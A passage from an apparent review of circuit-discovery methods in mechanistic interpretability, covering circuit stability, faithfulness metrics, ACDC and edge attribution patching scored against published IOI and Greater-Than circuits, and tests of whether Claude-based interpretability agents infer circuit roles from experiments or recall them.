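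Settings affected which circuit was found even when the data stayed the same. On Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which activations they used as replacements returned 28 and 10 connections. The Jaccard index of the two circuits was 0.086, or three shared connections. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts. The overlap on IOI was even lower, at 0.071, but it is less informative because none of the IOI circuits compared matched the model on more than 31% of prompts.

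Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several different circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since small samples and rough estimates could also produce the variation. The Jaccard index gives every connection the same weight, so it could miss a stable core among minor connections that vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

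### A guarantee against small changes in the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee a circuit's stability as well as measure it. They tested ResNets, a family of image classifiers, but no language models. Their "concept dataset" is a set of images of one class, and a circuit is a set of channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) that the model uses to recognise that class. They argue that existing methods overfit to this dataset, so replacing a few images with equally good ones can change the circuit.

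Their procedure can be wrapped around any discovery method:

1. Delete each image with probability 0.6 and run the discovery method on the images that remain. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a channel if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, and exclude it if the method rejects it in more than 95%, after allowing for sampling error. Abstain on all other channels and leave them out of the circuit.
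3. Calculate how many changes to the dataset the confident decisions can withstand.

The last step uses the formula

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p)⌋,

where τ is the voting threshold, p is the deletion probability, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so r = 1. The paper's introduction describes the guarantee as covering any r additions, removals or replacements, which here means a single image. Its main theorem is worded more strictly and covers *fewer* than r changes, which at r = 1 would be none at all, although the earlier result behind the proof appears to support the more generous reading. A larger guarantee is expensive. For r = 5 at the same threshold, the deletion probability would have to be about 0.89, leaving each run with only 11% of the images.

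The certified circuits also had advantages beyond the guarantee. When Anani and colleagues repeated the discovery on different kinds of images of the same classes, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the uncertified ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best certified circuits for the larger ResNet classified 96% of images correctly with 34% of the channels, while the best uncertified circuits classified 86% correctly with 70% of the channels. But the researchers tested each circuit on the class it had been selected for, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the full model was right 9% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits were usually right where the model was wrong, so they were not reproducing its behaviour, and their accuracy is poor evidence of faithfulness.

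The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, since the units and the scoring rule stay the same in all 1,000 runs. Anani and colleagues argue that abstention removes channels that respond to irrelevant cues, which is plausible for cues that appear in only some images. But if every dog photograph also showed grass, a channel that responds to grass could win the vote every time and be certified.

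### When faithfulness ranks the worse circuit higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it identifies the better of two existing circuits. They had reason to doubt this because ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, which then operate under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. They call this *context distortion*. A circuit might score well because it works with the altered inputs, and not because it does what the intact model does.

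They gave each circuit two scores. Validation faithfulness, F, is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts and given a minus sign so that higher is better. Held-out agreement, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, Q is how often the predicted year is later than the starting year.) They always computed Q with resampling, but they computed F with resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation. If B is the better circuit according to Q and W is the worse one, F *misranks* the pair when

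Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The two circuits in a pair always had the same size, so neither could win merely by keeping more of the network.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits instead of using discovery methods. They removed some of a circuit's components at random and added the same number from outside it, changing anywhere from a single component to 75% of the circuit. They used four circuits from pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than, and the built-in circuits of ten small artificial models. With resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. For Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, Q averaged 25.5 percentage points lower for the circuit with the higher F.

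Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%. In one of the artificial models, F never misranked an edited circuit against the built-in one, yet it misranked between 4.5% and 18.2% of the pairs in which both circuits were edited. A rediscovery test that only checked whether the score recognises the known circuit would not have revealed this problem, which would matter when the score was used on a model whose circuit is unknown.

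The second experiment used circuits that four automated methods had found. Three were ACDC, EAP-IG and plain edge attribution patching (EAP), and the fourth, Edge-SP, learns which connections to keep by optimisation. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits only within the same method and task. The results for the four language-model tasks were:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in Q, resampling |
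|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The losses in the last column are small. With 100 held-out prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so some of these reversals may reflect chance differences between the two sets of prompts. In the experiment with edited circuits, however, 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resampling in the language-model tasks involved losses of at least 5 points.

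To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and F gave the wrong order on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the order on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

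This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute. With 50 attempts, some of the measured effect could be due to chance, even with the check on a second set of prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also carry information the circuit could not have computed on its own, and they present the restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better way to score circuits.

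The more serious limitation is that Q also depends on an ablation. It measures agreement while resampled activations replace everything outside the circuit, so it is not a neutral measure of the mechanism. When F uses zero ablation, a misranked pair may partly reflect the difference that Miller and colleagues described. Zero ablation credits a circuit for supplying information common to all the prompts, but resampled activations already contain that information. Some of the 53.4% on Greater-Than may therefore arise because F and Q measure different things. The rates under resampling avoid this problem, though KL still compares whole distributions while Q depends only on the chosen answer.

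The same caution applies to the reference circuits. The published IOI circuit had a Q of 99%, but the published circuit for completing Python docstrings (the descriptions inside code) had only 34%, and three of the four automated methods did better on average. According to Miller and colleagues, the docstring team tested their circuit in the opposite direction, by restoring its activations in a run on a counterfactual prompt. The low score may therefore be due as much to the change of test as to a flaw in the circuit.

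### Changing an answer and steering it

A hypothesis has steered the result only if the designer made a choice because of it and that choice moved the result towards it. Sensitivity to a choice therefore isn't enough to show that experimenters get the circuits they expect. Many of the choices above don't meet the first condition. The number of sentences in an average and the order of averaging and dividing, for example, seem unlikely to reflect a belief about S-inhibition heads. A choice can also move the result away from the hypothesis, as the IOI team's first ablation did when it hid the importance of the duplicate token and induction heads.

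A direct test of steering would compare two groups of experimenters, one familiar with the published circuit and one not, with each experimenter choosing their own prompts, counterfactuals and metric. If the first group's circuits were closer to the published one, and the difference between groups exceeded the ordinary variation between bootstrap samples, the likely cause would be that group's knowledge of the published circuit.

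Stability doesn't rule out steering either. An IOI search that always used three-name counterfactuals and the logit difference could return the same circuit on 100 bootstrap datasets, but it would miss the component that raises the probability of names in general every time. Using several metrics gives only limited protection if they share the same ablation. Geng and colleagues calculated KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference from the same ablated runs of automatically discovered circuits. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the language-model tasks, all three metrics gave the worse circuit the better score.

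## Automated search scored against published circuits

In 2023, ACDC established the practice of scoring automated search methods against published circuits. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor, but they credit the paper with the lasting idea that algorithms can take over circuit discovery and be evaluated against known circuits.

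### How ACDC searches

ACDC begins with the whole network and cuts connections that make little difference to its output.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the network, one component at a time.
3. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the stored counterfactual value. Connections cut earlier stay cut.
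4. Measure how far the predictions now differ from the full model's, using KL divergence averaged over the prompts. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
5. Repeat until every connection has had its turn.

If G is the full model, H the current subgraph and H′ the same subgraph without the connection under test, ACDC cuts the connection when

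KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.30. A cut that raises it to 0.32 is kept, but a later cut that would raise it to 0.41 is undone. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

This procedure is slow because it runs the model separately for every connection, and one version of the graph that Conmy and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

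### Estimating the patches with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of those runs. It builds on a shortcut that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described for estimating every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP, as described earlier, multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, here the gradient of a loss L, such as the metric with its sign reversed:

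change in loss ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL.

This gives the right answer only if the gradient, or slope, stays the same all the way from one activation to the other.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching from the metric's slope, and this estimate often differs from the actual effect. In an invented example, the metric equals a component's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching lowers the metric by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

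Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, uses

change in loss ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x* + (k/m)(x − x*)),

where x and x* are the numerical encodings of the two prompts and k runs from 1 to m. They set m to 5. If the activation in the invented case moves in proportion to the blend of prompts, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and zero at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated drop in the metric is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. That is still below the true value of 1, but the connection no longer looks useless. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. EAP can't use it, because KL is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero.

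All three methods evaluate every possible receiver, so nobody has to select the name movers' queries in advance. A person still chooses the behaviour, prompts, counterfactuals and metric. They also decide how much to keep, by setting τ in ACDC or the number of connections in EAP and EAP-IG, and how finely to divide a receiver. The main IOI run in the ACDC paper treated each head as one unit, so it could not distinguish an influence on a head's query from one on its key or value.

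### ACDC's results on IOI and Greater-Than

Conmy and colleagues had to turn each published circuit into a list of connections before scoring against it, so the reference circuits were partly their own construction. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, then added all connections between those heads and the MLP layers, for a total of 1,041. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections that would have made up more than half of the circuit, and ended with 262.

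Conmy and colleagues scored the methods with ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves. At each threshold, a method has a true-positive rate, the share of the reference connections it keeps, and a false-positive rate, the share of all other connections it wrongly keeps. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second over many thresholds. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing, though they filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, which lowers the areas somewhat.

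They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they had adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. All three methods used counterfactual activations as replacements in these runs:

| Task | Objective | ACDC | SP | HISP |
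|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |

ACDC ranked first on both tasks with KL divergence and last on both with the task's own metric. Replacing activations with zeros also hurt ACDC, whose area under the curve with KL divergence fell to 0.539 on IOI and 0.701 on Greater-Than.

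Areas like 0.869 also look better than they are, because so few connections belong to the circuit. A setting that found 80% of the IOI connections and wrongly kept only 5% of the others would look excellent on the ROC plot, but it would return about 1,590 wrong connections along with about 830 correct ones.

The paper's best-known result is on Greater-Than, where ACDC kept 68 connections, all of them among the 262 in the published circuit. These made up only 26% of the circuit but included all five types of component. The run used probability difference, the objective on which ACDC's area under the curve, taken over all thresholds, was 0.461. A good threshold evidently existed, but the area under the curve does not measure whether a user could pick it without knowing the published circuit.

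With τ at 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads on IOI, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Conmy and colleagues say these nine are sufficient for the task, though the nine don't include the negative name movers. Their paper is inconsistent about the previous token heads, which it lists as found in one passage and missing in another. Lowering τ to 0.00398 added both groups, along with heads the IOI study had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. ROC scoring counts these unreported heads as mistakes, though they could equally be omissions from the reference circuit.

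With logit difference as the objective, the search did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. These heads lower Mary's logit, so cutting one increases the logit difference, which the cutting rule treats as an improvement. The resulting circuit can do the task better than the model it is meant to explain.

Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence partly for this reason, and partly because it recovered several circuits that researchers had found with other metrics. But an objective chosen because it recovers known circuits will score well on them. Knowledge of the correct circuits also influenced at least one other setting. In tests on the compiled Tracr models, they randomized the position information in the counterfactuals because the search otherwise missed everything that depended on position alone. Conmy had also worked on the IOI study, and his ACDC coauthor Heimersheim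 on the docstring circuit, so both knew those reference circuits at first hand.

### Why redundant components go missing

The IOI circuit's backup heads expose a more general weakness of searches that test one connection at a time. Conmy and colleagues illustrated it with a tiny transformer that computes an OR gate:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the outputs of two heads, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The output is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off. On a prompt where both are on, ACDC cuts the first head it tests, because the output stays at 1. It then tests the other head, sees the output fall to 0, and keeps it. The circuit contains whichever head came later in the order. Gradient methods can do worse. With both heads on, the input to ReLU is −1, where the function is flat, so both gradients are zero. HISP returned neither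 head.

Demanding a small, faithful circuit makes this worse, since dropping one of two redundant heads saves a component and costs nothing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching in both directions. The usual direction, called noising, puts counterfactual activations into a run on the original prompt. Denoising puts original activations into a run on the counterfactual. They distinguish three ways in which several senders can affect one receiver:

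| Gate | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND (needs all senders) | Large effect | Little effect |
| OR (needs any one sender) | Little effect | Large effect |
| ADDER (senders add up) | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Chen and colleagues run an existing search method once with noising and once with denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. This works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections, because with a larger noising circuit, some ADDER connections would be misclassified as AND.

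They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same receiver. The second cut added little damage for AND gates and much more for ADDER gates, while a single cut did little for OR gates. These results would partly match the labels anyway, because the labels already depend on what happens when the search changes one connection. Comparing one cut with two therefore gives better evidence than the effect of a single cut.

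Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that this approach fixes the possible kinds of interaction in advance. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and learns which sets have large effects, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. A main head and its backup can then be patched at the same time, so that neither can compensate for the other. The method can also "pin" later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate for a patch.

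Pinning reverses the ranking of two groups of heads in the IOI circuit. With ordinary patching, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 on the logit difference and their backups 0.74, so the backups would rank first. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The experimenters didn't have to specify which heads were the main ones, although they used the published groups to present this comparison.

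JuntaLearner's practical gain was smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested five tasks on each of three models and measured how much performance the model lost when they patched the heads each method had ranked highest. On a scale whose maximum is 1, JuntaLearner's default settings averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for patching heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect. Pinning every eligible head lowered the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching was speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

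### High overlap with low faithfulness

Redundancy can also lower overlap scores. If the model can do a task through either of two separate paths, a method might return one path while the published circuit lists the other. Both would be faithful, but they would not overlap.

The opposite can happen as well. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit, and measured its faithfulness as

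(m − b*) / (b − b*),

where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on the original prompts and b* its score on the counterfactuals. The result was 0%. The circuit contained almost all the right components but did no better than a model that had only seen counterfactual prompts. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

Their results for subject–verb agreement suggest how this can happen. At around 250 connections, the EAP circuit overlapped more with a circuit based on exact patching than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful. The EAP circuit lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the task depends on. An overlap score gives this connection no more weight than any of the hundreds of others.

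Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Node overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness across tasks (0.86), mostly because circuits with very little in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Overlap predicted faithfulness poorly for pairs between these extremes. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a node overlap of 0.58 on the Jaccard index. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

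They conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness separately. Faithfulness can't fully replace overlap with a reference circuit, since it can also rank the worse of two circuits higher, and a faithful circuit may still leave out components that work against the right answer. Measuring overlap would show that these components were missing if the reference circuit included them.

### How much overlap chance would produce

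An overlap score also needs a baseline. If a method picks n heads at random from N, and K of the N belong to the reference circuit, the probability of getting exactly k of them right follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average overlap is nK/N. Hanna and colleagues use this distribution to test whether two circuits share more components than chance would predict.

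Suppose that a method returns 26 heads for IOI and 17 of them are in the published circuit, which also has 26. The result means very different things depending on how many heads were really in contention:

| Heads in contention | Average overlap by chance | Probability of 17 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 in GPT-2 small | 26 × 26 / 144 = 4.7 | About 1 in a billion |
| 40, including all 26 in the circuit | 26 × 26 / 40 = 16.9 | About 61% |

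If a method selected 26 heads from all 144, getting 17 right would be strong evidence that it had found something. Random picking usually does as well when there are 40 heads to choose from. Only 14 of those 40 lie outside the circuit, so even the worst possible selection would get 12 right.

An experimenter could narrow the search openly by supplying a list of candidates. The prompts and metric could also narrow it, if only about 40 heads affect the metric on those prompts. That would be a real fact about the model, but any method that used patching on the same prompts would benefit from it, so it wouldn't help distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

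ACDC's result of nine correct heads out of nine is more convincing because luck is unlikely to explain it. The probability of picking nine circuit heads at random is about 1 in 18 million from 144 heads, and still only 1.1% from 40. But a search that uses gradients or patches doesn't pick at random, so a simple method with the same prompts and metric is a more demanding baseline. On IOI with KL divergence, one such method, HISP, reached an area of 0.789, compared with ACDC's 0.869. HISP therefore achieved most of ACDC's improvement over random guessing.

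Some overlap may also come from components that take part in many tasks. In the cross-task comparison, every pair of circuits had a node overlap of at least 0.25, which means that two circuits of equal size shared at least 40% of their nodes. But for most pairs of unrelated tasks, the circuit for one task had almost no faithfulness on the other. Researchers could use the overlap between the IOI circuit and a circuit for an unrelated task as a further baseline.

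### Known circuits as a positive control

None of this makes rediscovery pointless. Laboratories routinely run a positive control, a sample that they know contains what the test should detect. If the test comes back negative, they don't trust its other results. A published circuit can serve the same purpose. A search that misses the IOI circuit, with well-designed prompts and a suitable metric already in place, deserves less trust on a behaviour for which nobody has worked these out. Heavy guidance makes a failure more informative, because it removes most of the excuses. (A mismatch between the search's ablation and the reference's is one that remains.)

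The reference circuits also have their own evidence. Wang and colleagues supported their head groups with tests of copying, attention on random tokens and targeted changes to the position signal, none of which ACDC used. When an automatic search finds the same heads, the two lines of evidence support each other to some extent. Comparing the result with a human-found circuit can also reveal faults that a performance score would hide. Researchers could see that ACDC was missing the negative name movers because Wang and colleagues had already reported them, whereas judging by logit difference alone would have made their absence look like success.

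ACDC later helped with a behaviour that had no published circuit. Another team used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The resulting subgraph had an important path through the word "is", where the eighth MLP layer (MLP 7, counting from zero) had more incoming connections than any other component. The team then checked the attention patterns in the unaltered model and ran path patching on the intermediate steps. People again shaped the search, this time by giving "is" and a few other tokens their own nodes. But the evidence for the finding comes from the follow-up experiments, and ACDC's record on IOI was only a reason to try the method.

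A method that passes a positive control may still report circuits where there are none, so Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on networks with shuffled weights, which can no longer do the task. SP and HISP with zero ablation could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the trained model's behaviour, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

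A more basic limit is that overlap measures agreement with the published circuit, including its mistakes. In an invented example, suppose the true mechanism has 30 heads and the published circuit contains 22 of them plus four that don't belong. A method that repeats the published list scores 26 out of 26, despite including four wrong heads and missing eight correct ones. A method that finds the true 30 scores 22 out of 26, and its other eight heads are counted as false positives.

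A new method is most likely to share the published circuit's errors when it uses the same data. ACDC's IOI run used sentences from one of the original templates, with the original kind of three-name counterfactual. A component that behaves the same way on the IOI sentences and their counterfactuals would be missing from both the published circuit and ACDC's, and the scoring would count its absence as correct.

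When a method and a reference circuit disagree, the score doesn't show which is wrong. On the docstring task, ACDC left out two of the eight published heads, 0.2 and 0.4, and included head 1.0, which was not on the list. Conmy and colleagues concluded that 0.2 and 0.4 were irrelevant on the docstring prompts and removed them from the reference. The team that had published the circuit later added 1.0 because it improved performance. Scoring against the original list would have counted all three heads as ACDC's errors.

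## When a language model already knows the answer

Search algorithms such as ACDC contain no record of the interpretability literature, so knowledge of the IOI circuit can affect their results only through the settings people choose. An agent built on a language model, however, may have been trained on the published papers. It could then give the right answer without relying on its experiments, and a score based on the final answer would not reveal this. Haklay and colleagues studied this problem in their 2026 evaluation of interpretability agents.

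### An agent that explains one component at a time

Their agent runs on Claude and studies one attention head or MLP layer at a time. Besides the 20 task prompts, it starts with the component's layer and head number, the token position to examine and some initial results, so it has only to explain the circuit, not to locate it. (A benchmark of 84 circuits, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), also gives agents the located circuit.) The agent has four tools:

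- a token counter, which lists the tokens of a prompt with their positions
- attention maps, which show where a head attends from a given position
- the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token probabilities, to show which words it promotes
- activation patching, with counterfactual prompts that the agent writes itself

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes two to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments to decide between them. Its instructions require it to use patching and to test whether a component carries "semantic or positional information", which resembles Wang and colleagues' distinction between name and position signals. When the agent judges that one hypothesis is proven, it summarizes the component's function in up to three sentences. Finally, the system groups all the components by function.

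In the first results from one run on head 9.9, an IOI name mover, the head put between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention on the person who wasn't the giver. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that name, but doesn't do this for companies. This is close to the published role, but it credits 9.9 with choosing the right name, which Wang and colleagues traced to the S-inhibition heads. The agent had no path-patching tool to discover this division of labour.

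### Six circuits and a simple baseline

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits. The last column of the table shows how often a system would be right if it gave every component the most common role.

| Task | Model | Correct continuation | Components | Roles | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The recipient's name | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | The recipient's name | 14 | 7 | 29% |
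| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | A later year | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "O", after "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 XL | The colour of an object described earlier | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity Tracking | LLaMA-7B | The object in a given box | 61 | 4 | 66% |

The list for IOI in GPT-2 small leaves out the eight backup name movers.

Haklay and colleagues used three accuracy measures to compare the results with the published analyses. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose description matches the published role, as judged by GPT-5. Component assignment accuracy measures how well the system's groups agree with the published groups. The third measure compares the descriptions of whole groups. The baseline was a one-shot system that also ran on Claude. It received experimental results but could not request more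 or revise its first answer.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, yet its scores were comparable to the baseline's. The initial results may already have been enough for many components, as they nearly were for component 9.9. The measures may also have missed what the extra experiments achieved, because they don't count checks that a hypothesis holds on new kinds of sentences. Or both systems may have known or guessed much of the answer before they saw any results.

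The quality of the published role labels also limited the scores. Besides the doubtful "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, Haklay and colleagues found questionable labels in the Entity Tracking circuit. The original paper on that circuit labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the queried box and promote it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention more than half the time. One head did so in 90% of cases and another in 2%. Attention is only part of the evidence, and replacing a head's value rarely made the correct object more likely, so few of the heads seem to lower its probability. But the label fits some heads much better than others.

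### Recall and informed guesses

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude had memorized the IOI circuit by asking it to describe the circuit without experiments or web access. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence. The reply printed in their paper assigns the correct role to 16 of the 18 heads in the table, including all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It omits the two negative name movers and adds two wrong heads to the duplicate token group.

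GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It listed two of the three name movers but mislabeled two duplicate token heads as previous token heads. A judge that can recall the expected answer might grade a vague description leniently, although Haklay and colleagues did not measure this.

Claude's ordinary work gave little sign that it remembered the published roles. It never said it recognized the IOI task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terminology, although the one-shot system did describe head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though Claude could list nearly all of them on request, so an imperfect score is not evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

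Claude repeatedly said that it did not recognize the Entity Tracking circuit, but it suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle layers store the link, and late heads find the queried box and copy its object. This broadly matches the published analysis. Claude could have worked it out from the example, because any system that solves the task has to connect boxes with objects and then look up the object in the queried box.

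The layer and head numbers make guessing even easier. In the Greater-Than circuit, all four MLP layers have one role and all eight heads have the other, so a system could get every role right just by telling MLP layers from heads. In the acronym circuit, every head in layers 1 to 4 passes information from word to word, the one head in layer 5 is a bridge, and every head from layer 8 onwards copies a letter. Someone who expected early layers to gather information and late layers to produce the answer could get much of this right without running any experiments.

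### Adding noise to the results

To find out whether the systems used their experimental evidence on IOI, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it by increasing amounts. They randomly permuted the values in each result and mixed the permuted version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × permuted.

At α = 0 the system receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled one. The researchers used seven values of α (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1), with three runs at each. Component functionality accuracy hardly changed at the lower noise levels but fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7.

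A system that ignored its results would have scored about the same at every noise level, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. But up to 0.7, where accuracy held steady, the systems may have relied on memory or may have recovered the true pattern despite the noise. Recovery is more plausible than α = 0.7 suggests. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the permutation moves that 0.9 to "copper". At α = 0.7, "copper" gets about 0.63 and "Mary" about 0.27. After "John gave a drink to", it isn't hard to tell that "copper" is the noise. At α = 0.9, "Mary" gets only about 0.09, which leaves less of the true pattern to recover.

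The drop at high noise is also weaker evidence of inference than it looks. Permuting the results replaces real evidence with false evidence, and the agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A system could therefore recall an answer from memory, keep it when the results roughly fit, and abandon it when they obviously don't. It would show the same drop, even though it used the experiments only to check a remembered answer. Testing for this would require withholding the results or replacing them with ones that consistently point to a different answer.

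### Tests for recall, guessing and inference

A biology study used both kinds of test. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and the data needed to answer them. They then edited the data files to either remove the evidence for the right answer or make the data point to a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

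Agents built on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data. Only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded, meaning they were correct on the original data, followed the evidence when it was reversed, and changed or came with a warning when the data was removed. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

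Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, but familiar names had often led them to stay with what they already believed. These were multiple-choice questions in another field, and the codes also removed useful clues about meaning, so the percentages may not carry over to circuits. The method does, and could be adapted like this:

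| Possible source of the answer | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a published circuit | Renumber the heads within each layer | The agent still gives the published role to the old number |
| A guess from the task | Supply the prompts and component numbers but no results | Accuracy stays close to that of a full run |
| Inference from experiments | Change what a component does, and confirm the change independently | The agent's description changes to match |

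Renumbering the heads in a layer doesn't affect the model because they all read the same input and their outputs are added together. Researchers could swap the numbers of name mover 9.9 and head 9.4 without changing any prediction. An agent that relied on memorized numbers instead of its measurements would then mislabel both heads. The test wouldn't catch an agent that remembered the list of roles and looked for a head to fit each one. For that, researchers would need a circuit whose roles are not in the literature.

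The one-shot baseline cannot replace the test for guessing, because it also received experimental results. A run without results would show how much of the score a model can get without evidence. For the last test, researchers could swap the weights of two heads with different roles. They would first have to measure the effect of the swap, because a head moved to another layer receives different inputs and may not have the same role there.

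### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need a published answer, based on the idea that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They swapped two heads' query and key weights (their QK circuits) and, separately, their value and output weights (their OV circuits), then measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions on 40 task examples.

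They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If p is the original distribution, q the distribution after the swap and m their average, then

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The distance between two heads is the average of the two square roots:

distance = ½ (√JSD(QK swap) + √JSD(OV swap)).

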